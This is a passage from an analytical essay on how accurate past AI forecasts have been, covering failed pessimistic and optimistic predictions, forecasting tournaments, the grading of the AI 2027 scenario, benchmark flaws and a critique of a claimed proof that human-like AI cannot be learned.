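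Correct pessimistic predictions are hard to count because most of them were never interesting. A commenter on *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a LessWrong discussion thread, recommends reading the archives of old journals, which are full of supposed breakthroughs that came to nothing. Someone who doubted every breakthrough reported in those journals would usually have been right.

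Muehlhauser's readers offered perpetual motion and squaring the circle as examples of justified pessimism. Both are even better examples than they may look, because the Paris Academy of Sciences was right to dismiss them before there was proof that they were impossible. In 1775 it announced that it would no longer examine claims to have done either. The academicians had good arguments and a long history of failed attempts, but physicists did not establish the conservation of energy until the 1840s, and Ferdinand von Lindemann did not prove that squaring the circle is impossible until 1882.

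Lists of failed predictions can also include some that did not fail. In the 2013 thread, Muehlhauser gave four examples of mistaken pessimism about AI, including Pólya and Mortimer Taube, a pioneer of document indexing who had written in 1960 that machines could not play chess. Another commenter checked Taube's letter and found that he had not denied that a machine could choose good moves. Taube thought that playing chess involves something like a person's experience of seeing the board, which a machine would lack. Muehlhauser then marked the example as apparently wrong. As with Pólya, the quotation had been taken as a claim about performance that its author may not have intended.

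### Simon's ten years

Optimists about AI have an equally embarrassing list of failed predictions. In November 1957, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, told an audience that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn and that create", and made four predictions for the next ten years.

| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | In 1967 programs could beat some amateurs. Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. |
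| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | None had by 1967. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. |
| A computer will write music that critics find aesthetically valuable | A computer had already composed a string quartet by 1957, but critics have never agreed on when this prediction came true, if it has. |
| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs | This had not happened by 1967. Many psychologists now build computer models, but most theories still do not take that form. |

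Simon was wrong about chess by 30 years, but anyone who said that a computer would never be champion was wrong too. A missed deadline is evidence that the forecaster got the timing wrong, but much weaker evidence that the thing is impossible.

Simon also had some evidence for his view. A chess program at Los Alamos had beaten a beginner on a reduced board in 1956, and he and his colleagues had written a program that proved 38 of 52 theorems from a standard work on logic. In 1958 they wrote that only "moderate extrapolation" from existing programs was needed.

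### Dreyfus's attack

Eight years into Simon's decade, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared the predictions with the results in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation. He reported that a ten-year-old novice had beaten Simon's chess program in 35 moves in its last official game. He traced a geometry program's proof to Pappus, around the year 300, although a leading researcher had praised the program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Machine translation had received about $16 million in government money over ten years, and one of its pioneers now called the outlook "grim".

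Dreyfus saw the same pattern in game playing, problem solving and machine translation. In each field, a program did something simple, its builders announced the rest would follow, and then progress slowed. He thought calling such early successes progress towards intelligence was like climbing a tree and claiming progress towards the moon.

Dreyfus also had an explanation, which he illustrated with a chess player's commentary. The player notices that a rook is undefended before working through the possible moves. Simon's group estimated that people consider far fewer than 100 positions before they move, so Dreyfus doubted that the player had found the rook by checking every piece. He thought that cues from all over the board, on the fringe of the player's attention, had made that corner look promising. The programs had nothing like this. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, looking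 six moves ahead means examining over 700 million sequences, and every rule for skipping some of them also risked skipping the best one.

This was a good account of what the programs of 1965 lacked. Armstrong and colleagues call much of the paper astoundingly prescient, especially on the ambiguity of language and the importance of context. But Dreyfus also claimed that significant progress on the harder kinds of intelligent activity "must await computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only known prototype. Two years later, a digital computer running the program Mac Hack beat him at chess. Dreyfus had said that no program could *yet* play even amateur chess, which was a fair description in 1965, so the game is weaker evidence against him than people who tell the story suggest.

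The later history of chess does more damage to Dreyfus's argument. Deep Blue won mainly by searching about 200 million positions per second, the brute-force counting that Dreyfus thought could not keep up with the growth in possibilities. In 2017 the program AlphaZero beat the best conventional program while searching about a thousandth as many positions per second, because it had learned from its own games which moves were worth considering. That is close to the ability Dreyfus said was missing, and it runs on digital hardware. Like Rutherford, he had a sound objection to one method and wrongly applied it to every other method.

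### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a 2016 conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, but added that it might take ten.

A doctor who ignored Hinton and began a five-year residency in 2016 would have finished in 2021, during a shortage of radiologists. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and he thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

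This defence has some merit. In a Swedish breast-screening trial with over 100,000 women, AI support reduced scan readings by 44%, and the clinics found more cancers. But radiologists also decide which scans to order, carry out procedures and discuss results with other doctors, so a program can do much of the reading without replacing them. Hinton's forecast about image analysis was at least partly right, but his advice about training radiologists was bad.

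Like Rutherford, Simon and Hinton were leading experts speaking about their own field, but they erred in the opposite direction. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* collects one failed prediction from each of 23 forecasters, and all but one of them expected something too soon. This doesn't show that optimism is the more common mistake, because Keenable picked the examples and a pessimist who says "never" sets no deadline to miss.

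### A database of predictions

Armstrong and Sotala tried to improve on a hand-picked list. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute searched the literature for every AI prediction they could find since 1950. They collected 257, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong then reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the middle of the range if the forecaster gave one, or the year by which the forecaster said AI was as likely as not.

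Predictions of when AI would arrive often differed by 50 years, even when they were made at about the same time. The most common prediction was that AI was 16 to 25 years away, which was the answer in 34% of the 62 predictions labelled "expert" and 39% of the 33 labelled "non-expert". The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed a similar pattern. Predicting AI in 20 years makes a forecaster's work sound important, and the forecaster will probably have moved on before anyone can check. Only 12 of 55 forecasters chose a date within five years of their own expected death, so the data did not support another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying.

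The comparison of experts with non-experts was the part that rested on a misread column. Grace noticed that exactly 62 predictions carried the label "expert authority", which meant that they rested on expert opinion, so an expert who gave an argument could end up among the non-experts. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, appeared in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

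| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but their predictions no longer look alike. *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, from AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, also finds that AGI researchers expect human-level AI sooner than other AI researchers do. The most optimistic members of the two groups differ by about five years, and the least optimistic by at least 60. AGI researchers may know more, or people who think AGI is close may be more likely to work on it.

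AI Impacts also cleaned the data, removing duplicates, survey averages and repeated predictions by the same person, among other changes, which left 65 of the 95 predictions (*MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*). People who chose to make a public prediction gave dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys.

The most serious problem for anyone studying pessimism is that the database left out some pessimistic predictions. Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, had bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* explains that the original database recorded this as a prediction by Kurzweil and ignored Kapor's side. Another source had apparently asked a group whether AI would come within 70 years, much later, or never. The database included the people who answered "within 70 years" and left out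 the rest.

AI Impacts has since corrected at least some of this. But its original collection had the opposite fault to Muehlhauser's list, which includes only denials that failed. Neither the original collection nor the list can show whether experts are more often too optimistic or too pessimistic.

### Wrong but reasonable

Some pessimistic predictions that failed were also the best judgment anyone could have made at the time. In the 2013 thread, Yudkowsky asks for examples where the case against a technology was stronger than the case for it, given what people knew when the prediction was made. He excludes any technology that took more than about 70 years to arrive. His readers proposed about a dozen examples and disagreed about nearly all of them.

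Yudkowsky's example is Fermi, whom he had criticized for giving nuclear weapons only a 10% chance. A reader later persuaded him that every route to a bomb probably depended on uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. If the Earth had contained much less uranium-235, Fermi would have looked wise.

A commenter defended Fermi on other grounds. Whether splitting a nucleus releases the neutrons that a chain reaction needs depends on the same physics in every element, so the elements would probably all work or all fail, and the chance that at least one would work stays near 10%. If 20 elements each had an independent 10% chance, that probability would be 88%, but this calculation treats related possibilities as independent, as MYCIN did with related symptoms. Yudkowsky thought in 2013 that Fermi's estimate might have been justifiable, but he used Fermi as an example of misplaced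 confidence again in his 2017 essay.

Lord Kelvin calculated in the nineteenth century that the Sun could be only some tens of millions of years old, because he knew of no energy source that would last longer. Nuclear fusion, which powers the Sun, had not yet been discovered. His mistake seems reasonable, although geologists already had some evidence that the Earth was much older. Commenters argued about whether his estimate was pessimistic until one pointed out that it also implied the Sun would burn out much sooner.

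Graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, shows how people can use a sound theory to rule out too much. Physicists had a respectable argument that such flat crystals would be unstable, but Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov isolated one in 2004. One commenter said the argument was right about a free sheet, which tends to scroll up, but he thought it was "not justifiable at all" to forget that you can put the sheet on a backing.

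The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that people would never know the chemical composition of the stars. Some commenters called this a blunder. Others thought it was justifiable, because scientists did not learn until the 1850s that each element absorbs and emits light at its own wavelengths. I think both sides have a point, because Comte had good reason to say that nobody knew how to find out the composition, but much less reason to say that nobody ever would.

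Pólya's remark seems to belong with Comte's. In 1954 nobody could have built a machine with the background of a historian or a lawyer, and it was sensible to doubt that anyone would soon. But Turing had already proposed in 1950 that machines might learn from experience as children do, and Pólya gave no reason to think this could never work.

Optimists deserve the same allowance. In 1955 McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues proposed that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues think this would have seemed the most reliable forecast available, because the four proposers knew better than almost anyone what computers could do. Dreyfus had no background in computing, so a careful reader in 1965 who went by credentials would have trusted the optimists, who turned out to be wrong.

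### What one failed "never" proves

Muehlhauser's side has a good reply to all this. Suppose somebody argues that you can be certain a technology is impossible because a leading expert is certain of it. One counterexample is enough to refute that general rule, even if someone picked it for its outcome.

Rutherford is a better counterexample than Pólya because he knew as much about the atom as anyone alive. Pólya was an authority on plausible reasoning but not on computers, and he began his denial with "I think".

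The reply is valid, but it shows only that a leading expert's denial should not bring your probability down to zero, not how far above zero it should be. If experts had made 3,000 denials and were right to be 99.9% sure of each, you would still expect three to fail, enough for a list as long as Muehlhauser's. His supporters can answer that experts of Rutherford's standing have surely not ruled out 3,000 technologies with that much confidence. They may be right, but they would have to count the denials to show it.

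Even a small probability can be worth acting on. The physicist Leo Szilard recalled that in 1939 Fermi dismissed a chain reaction as a remote possibility, and that Isidor Rabi asked him what he meant by "remote". Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote if people may die of it, as a patient given that figure by a doctor would understand. Szilard kept working on the chain reaction, and within months he and Fermi were experimenting on it together.

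## What scored forecasts show about the direction of error

Muehlhauser and his critics both need a count of forecasts that includes the ones that came true. Several groups have made such counts for recent AI. They set questions, collected answers before the outcomes were known, and published the results whatever they were, so nobody could choose examples by their outcome.

### What a forecast needs before anyone can score it

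A usable forecast answers a fixed question, states a probability, and comes with a rule for deciding what happened. Many well-known predictions lack at least one of these. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts for that year, quotes Elon Musk: "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year." The reviewer marks this mostly false but finds it hard to judge because AI's abilities are so uneven. Aidan McLau's prediction is much easier to score: he gave a 60% chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. None did, though one miss at 60% proves little.

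The rules for scoring a forecast can matter as much as the number forecast. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, sought forecasts of the best score AI would reach by 30 June 2023 on MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the best score was 69.6%. A few weeks later, a version of GPT-4 that could run its own programs reached 84.3%. A program can try a thousand possible answers to a contest problem without any insight into it. The rules excluded calculators, so the higher score would not have counted even if it had come in time.

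For a quantity such as a test score, forecasters usually give a range and a median, the value they think the result is equally likely to fall above or below. One result above the median means little, but if nearly all results land above the forecast medians, the forecasters were too pessimistic.

### Contest mathematics

Steinhardt commissioned his first forecasts in 2021, when the best score on MATH was 6.9%. Forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accuracy, expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022, and the score was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level, they expected 57.1% and the score was 67.5%. Both results fell outside their 90% ranges. They were slightly too optimistic about a test of recognizing images altered to fool the program, expecting 70.4% when the result was 66.6%.

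A fourth forecast, about recognizing actions in videos, was close. If the four questions were independent, well-calibrated forecasters would see two or more results outside their 90% ranges only about 5% of the time. Steinhardt described progress on MATH as much faster than predicted in a 2022 talk, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*

That description is fair, but the size of the miss depended on the chance timing of one model's release. Minerva, which raised the record from 7% to 50%, came out on the day the question closed. If it had come out a day later, the record would have stood at about 7%, and the same forecast of 12.7% would have been too optimistic. One participant also recalls that Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter.

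Forecasts were better the following year. Steinhardt had published his own in July 2022, and the results fell at the 41st percentile of his range for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus did slightly better than he did, while Hypermind's forecasters missed MMLU badly again. Steinhardt had the impression from hallway conversations that other AI researchers were even more pessimistic than Hypermind's forecasters, but researchers who later entered formal forecasts, with small rewards for accuracy, did better than generalists. The scientists who told Muehlhauser "more than 50 years" were also speaking in conversation, and might have answered differently if asked to bet.

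### Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test in which 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity, including AI, climate change and nuclear war. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

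Both groups were too pessimistic about AI, and the superforecasters more so. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
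| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

How much this counts against the forecasters depends on how closely the four results were linked. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 32,000. But better language models raise all four results at once. If the four were certain to happen together or not at all, the joint probability would be close to the lowest single probability, 2.3%, or 1 in 43. The right figure is somewhere between these two. For the experts, the same calculations give a range of 1 in 500 to 1 in 12.

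The experts were pessimistic but not very confident, since giving a result a 25% chance means treating it as a real possibility. The superforecasters' 2.3% for the Olympiad is closer to what Muehlhauser had in mind, though still far from "never".

The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times as high, and the experts' was 60 times. So these forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Their better record on AI may be partly due to enthusiasm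 for their own subject, as well as knowledge of it.

Across the 38 questions, individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat either of two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did much better than a typical individual and perhaps slightly better than the no-change rule, but not better than the trend rule.

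### Two forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked them to forecast the top AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming contest problems. The best model had scored 0% on these problems when *LiveCodeBench Pro* introduced the test. The median expert expected the top score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

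Progress that the experts had expected to take five years seemed to have happened within weeks. But a commenter points out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. A model that could solve 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty. The record is also the best score among several models, which makes a lucky result more likely. The forecast was wrong about the record, but it underestimated the models' ability by less than five years of progress.

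The panel's next question about software came in spring 2026. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete by how long a human expert would need for them. At 80% reliability, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the public 3 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

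This does not yet count as an error by the experts, because the record was still below their median and the question covers the whole year. But their forecast implied a marked slowdown. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between 20 April and the end of December means doubling about every seven months, whereas METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days for the length of task that models complete half the time. If the 80% figure grew at that rate, it would reach nearly six hours by the end of the year.

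Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies when AI will reach human level, made the same kind of error. In January 2026 she forecast the length of tasks that AI would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year. She writes in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that her forecast already looked clearly too conservative by early March. She had come third among 421 people in a survey about AI progress in 2025, so people who follow the subject also make this mistake.

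### AI 2027 and its grades

The best-documented errors in the other direction come from *AI 2027*, a scenario that a small team at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In early 2026 the team graded the scenario's account of 2025 by comparing the actual pace of events with the pace it described. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion at publication, and the scenario had it reaching $500 billion in June 2025. It reached that figure by October, so the rise took about six months instead of about two, roughly a third of the scenario's pace.

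*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that events moved at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, averaged over several categories. The largest benchmark miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from real projects. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, was slightly higher than in the scenario.

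The 65% figure depends on how one averages. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which grew roughly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team preferred to average the categories because it thought the predictions about computing power were less informative. That choice seems sensible, and it made the team's own score worse.

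The team graded the scenario again in the summer of 2026 and put the pace at 70 to 90%. This figure is higher than the earlier one, but the two grades cover different predictions. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the new grade leaves out the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the SWE-bench miss, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. The scenario's prediction that China would merge its AI projects in mid-2026 had not come true either.

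Progress slower than the scenario's is also not quite the same as a forecasting error. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted it to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed. Its dates were close to the lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. In the scenario, AI codes better than the best human programmers in March 2027, but Lifland himself expected that around 2030. Progress at 65% or even 90% of the scenario's pace shows that the scenario was too fast, but it can hardly show that Lifland's own forecast was too early.

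### Benchmarks and effects in the world

Many people think forecasters underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate what it does outside the laboratory. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says models become more impressive as fast as the optimists expect, but more useful only as fast as the pessimists expect. The survey in which Cotra came third is a good test of this view because it asked the same 421 people about both test scores and effects outside the laboratory. Most respondents were fairly junior, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

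Five of its questions were about benchmarks. As well as SWE-bench Verified, these were RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, where 1 is the level of human experts), Cybench (cybersecurity contests), OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) and FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics). Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the answers with the results. The table puts them together with the other forecasts that gave a number or a date:

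| Question | Forecast | Result | The forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 (Hypermind) | 12.7% | 50.3% | too low |
| MMLU, June 2022 (Hypermind) | 57.1% | 67.5% | too low |
| Altered images, June 2022 (Hypermind) | 70.4% | 66.6% | too high |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 85% | 74.5% | too high |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 (survey) | 88% | 80.9% | too high |
| RE-Bench, end of 2025 (survey) | 1.1 | 1.13 | about right |
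| Cybench, end of 2025 (survey) | 62% | 82% | too low |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 (survey) | 60% | 72.6% | too low |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 (survey) | 40% | 40.7% | about right |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems, 2026 (expert panel) | 14% | at least 33% | too low |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue in 2025 (*AI 2027*) | $18 billion | about $20 billion | slightly too low |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 (survey) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | too low |
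| OpenAI valued at $500 billion (*AI 2027*) | June 2025 | October 2025 | too early |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem, 2025 (survey) | 2% | about 0.6% | too high |

The scored forecasts give some support to the first half of the common view. Five of the ten benchmark forecasts were too low, and these included the largest errors. Three were too high, and two were almost exactly right.

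The survey's respondents underestimated AI revenue by nearly half, even though they were probably more excited about AI than almost anyone. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was out of date. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and tripling from the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold. It has since moved further ahead of *AI 2027*, according to a reply from one of the scenario's graders on Second Thoughts.

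Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness, however, because customers may be paying for something that hasn't helped them much yet. The most direct measure in these forecasts is "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a programmer's work. *AI 2027* did poorly on this, mainly because its team later lowered its estimate of the starting uplift. The figure is still uncertain. A METR study found that AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, but METR thought this too low because people who find AI useful were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 4 times. Until these estimates converge, forecasts of uplift can't be scored reliably.

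Survey respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the dangers its models pose. They gave 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for models acting on their own, and OpenAI raised both ratings. They gave only 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised that rating too. The fourth question, about persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

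*AI 2027* correctly predicted that AI agents for consumers would struggle to catch on while coding agents did well. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's Instant Checkout, a shopping feature that had disappointing results in a trial with Walmart. But the scenario and the survey both expected the public to care more about AI than it did. The four real-world forecasts in the table include two clear errors in each direction, and two of the four are about revenue, so the sample is too small to show that people overestimate AI's effects in the world.

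### Who makes which error

The direction of error depends a good deal on who is forecasting. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who writes about AI, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had been the most pessimistic. AI experts came closer but still underestimated progress, as did Todd himself. For the most part, only the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic, and by his account only a little.

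"A little" is an understatement. Todd says that a reader would have done well to assume that whatever the company heads promised in six months would take six to 18 months, or up to three times as long.

Public boasts about AI look even worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks a dozen of the most prominent predictions. Of the five it had settled by August 2026, only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal came true. The other four, including Hinton's about radiologists and Musk's about 2025, were too optimistic. But this list is also hand-picked, and the most prominent predictions are mostly ones that promise a lot.

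### Why a moving median is not an error

The best-known numbers in this debate are median dates for human-level AI, and they have moved a lot. In October 2023, Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In the 2022 survey, the date was 2060. The later group disagreed with the earlier one by 13 years, but neither date has arrived, so the change doesn't show that the earlier group was wrong.

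A change of opinion can still be weak evidence of an earlier mistake. If you can predict that your estimate of the chance of AI by 2047 will be higher next year, you should raise it now. A forecaster who keeps revising in the same direction is therefore probably reacting too slowly.

The recent revisions have gone in both directions, though. According to *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), Metaculus users in early 2026 expected "weakly general AI" in February 2028 and a more demanding kind in July 2033. By late July, Metaculus's question list showed that the first date had moved later, to August 2028, and the second earlier, to October 2032. The *AI 2027* team's dates moved later during 2025 and slightly earlier in 2026.

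Medians from different surveys are also hard to compare. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, but these are dates by which most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100. The wording problem in the 2016 survey persisted in the 2023 survey, where asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the median from 2047 to 2116.

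### Flawed tests and too few long forecasts

Some of the apparent forecasting errors may be due to faulty tests. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems explained why SWE-bench scores had stalled near 80%, since earlier checks suggested that only 5 to 10% of the problems were faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved everything else would score about 84%, which is below both the 85% in *AI 2027* and the survey's 88%. This limit isn't strict, because 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. Even so, forecasters who looked too optimistic may have been partly right about the models' ability but wrong about how well the test measured it.

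Accurate forecasts can be lucky for similar reasons. The survey's median for FrontierMath was off by less than one point, but in June 2026 Epoch AI published a new version of the benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. METR's estimates also changed when it revised its tasks in January 2026. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

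Nearly all these forecasts looked ahead three years or less, whereas Pólya said "never" and Muehlhauser's scientists said 50 years. The longest-range forecasts that anyone has scored come from the 2016 survey of 352 researchers, who also gave dates for a list of narrower achievements. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, judged that the researchers had expected nine of these achievements by early 2023 and that ten had happened.

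He also gave the forecasts a Brier score, the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that doesn't. A lower score is better. In a corrected version of the article, the researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if all their waiting times had been 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if the times had been shorter by the same factor. So the survey shows no clear lean towards pessimism or optimism. Nor does it show great skill, since answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25.

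Scott Alexander, in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, was much more impressed by the first survey until he looked at the next one, from 2022. Researchers in that survey placed several achievements about five years away, but a commenter on Levermore's scoring points out that ChatGPT managed some of them within months. At least one had already happened when the survey came out. The commenter suspects that the researchers in the first survey were just lucky.

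Another way to test a long forecast is to score its parts. In 2020 Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI and when somebody could afford it, and arrived at a date in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that most of her assumptions held up, including those about spending and the price of computing, but that her date now looks about twenty years too late. Most of the error came from her pessimistic estimate of how fast better methods would reduce the computation needed, which was the number she had said she was least sure of. She assumed an improvement of 30% a year, and the retrospective puts the real figure at 200%. Over five years, the first rate makes a given amount of computation about 4 times as effective, and the second makes it 243 times as effective.

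Detailed scenarios take a long time to test too. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight predictions from a 2024 essay forecasting AGI by 2027. Three were on track, and four were still open or too early to judge. The one clear miss underestimated freely available models by predicting that they would fade.

We can't yet use people's accuracy on short forecasts to judge whose long forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions was almost uncorrelated with their views about the risks of this century. The next group of questions closes in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance, and the superforecasters gave it 1%.

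## How to weigh a present claim that AI cannot do something

Nobody has yet scored enough long-range predictions about what AI cannot do to show whose to trust, so we have to judge each present claim by what supports it. Most rest on a theorem, an argument about how a certain kind of system works, a failed test, or the fact that nobody knows how to make AI do the thing. A theorem can justify near-certainty for centuries, while a failed test may be out of date within months.

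*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) sorts the arguments more finely, by the type of limit they claim. One type is the category error, the claim that it makes no sense to credit a machine with a certain ability. People who argue this way aren't predicting what machines will do, so a forecaster can set the argument aside. Pólya's remark about background may have been of this type.

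### A proof about learning human behaviour

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that nobody can in practice create human-like AI by machine learning. They conclude that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. They extend this to single abilities such as language and problem-solving.

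They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave. Each item pairs a situation, s, with something a person did in it. She may use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit, that chooses human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance:

P(A(s) is human-like) ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

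Here |B| is the number of possible behaviours and |B_s| is the number that a person might show in situation s, so the fraction is the success rate of blind guessing. The margin ε(n) may shrink as the situations get more complex, but only slowly. If 5 of 100 behaviours are human-like in every situation, guessing works 5% of the time, and a 6% success rate might be enough for Ingenia.

The proof uses her method to solve another problem. You are given inputs with yes-or-no answers and must determine whether a short, fast program gets every answer right or no program that short does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that, under assumptions most computer scientists accept, this problem is intractable, meaning that no fast method always solves it.

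If Ingenia had a fast learning method, you could give it some of the examples, let it produce a program, and test that program on fresh examples. If the best program from several runs beats guessing, a perfect program must exist. Otherwise, there almost certainly isn't one. This would be a fast solution to a problem that has none, so her method can't exist.

This reasoning requires Ingenia's method to work on any source of examples that a computer can sample quickly. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that Ingenia needs it to work only on human behaviour. No learner can succeed on some sources, such as one that scrambles its inputs with a cryptographic function. Human behaviour is much more regular. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess.

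Guerzhoy then replaces human behaviour in the proof with the labels of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image recognition, and every step still applies. The proof would show that nobody can train a program to label those photographs, though researchers did so in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

Van Rooij and colleagues made Ingenia's task easier than the real one by giving her perfect data and a very easy target, but they also made it harder by requiring her method to cope with every source. Their result therefore doesn't establish a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, although they present it as one.

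One might repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour includes the hard cases. Guerzhoy doubts this, because people have little working memory and do long calculations on paper. If the data include what they write down, the pattern may be much easier to learn. Leaving out those notes can make learning impossible, but for a trivial reason. For example, nobody could learn to predict the messages that a person encrypts with a secret one-time pad, a random key used only once.

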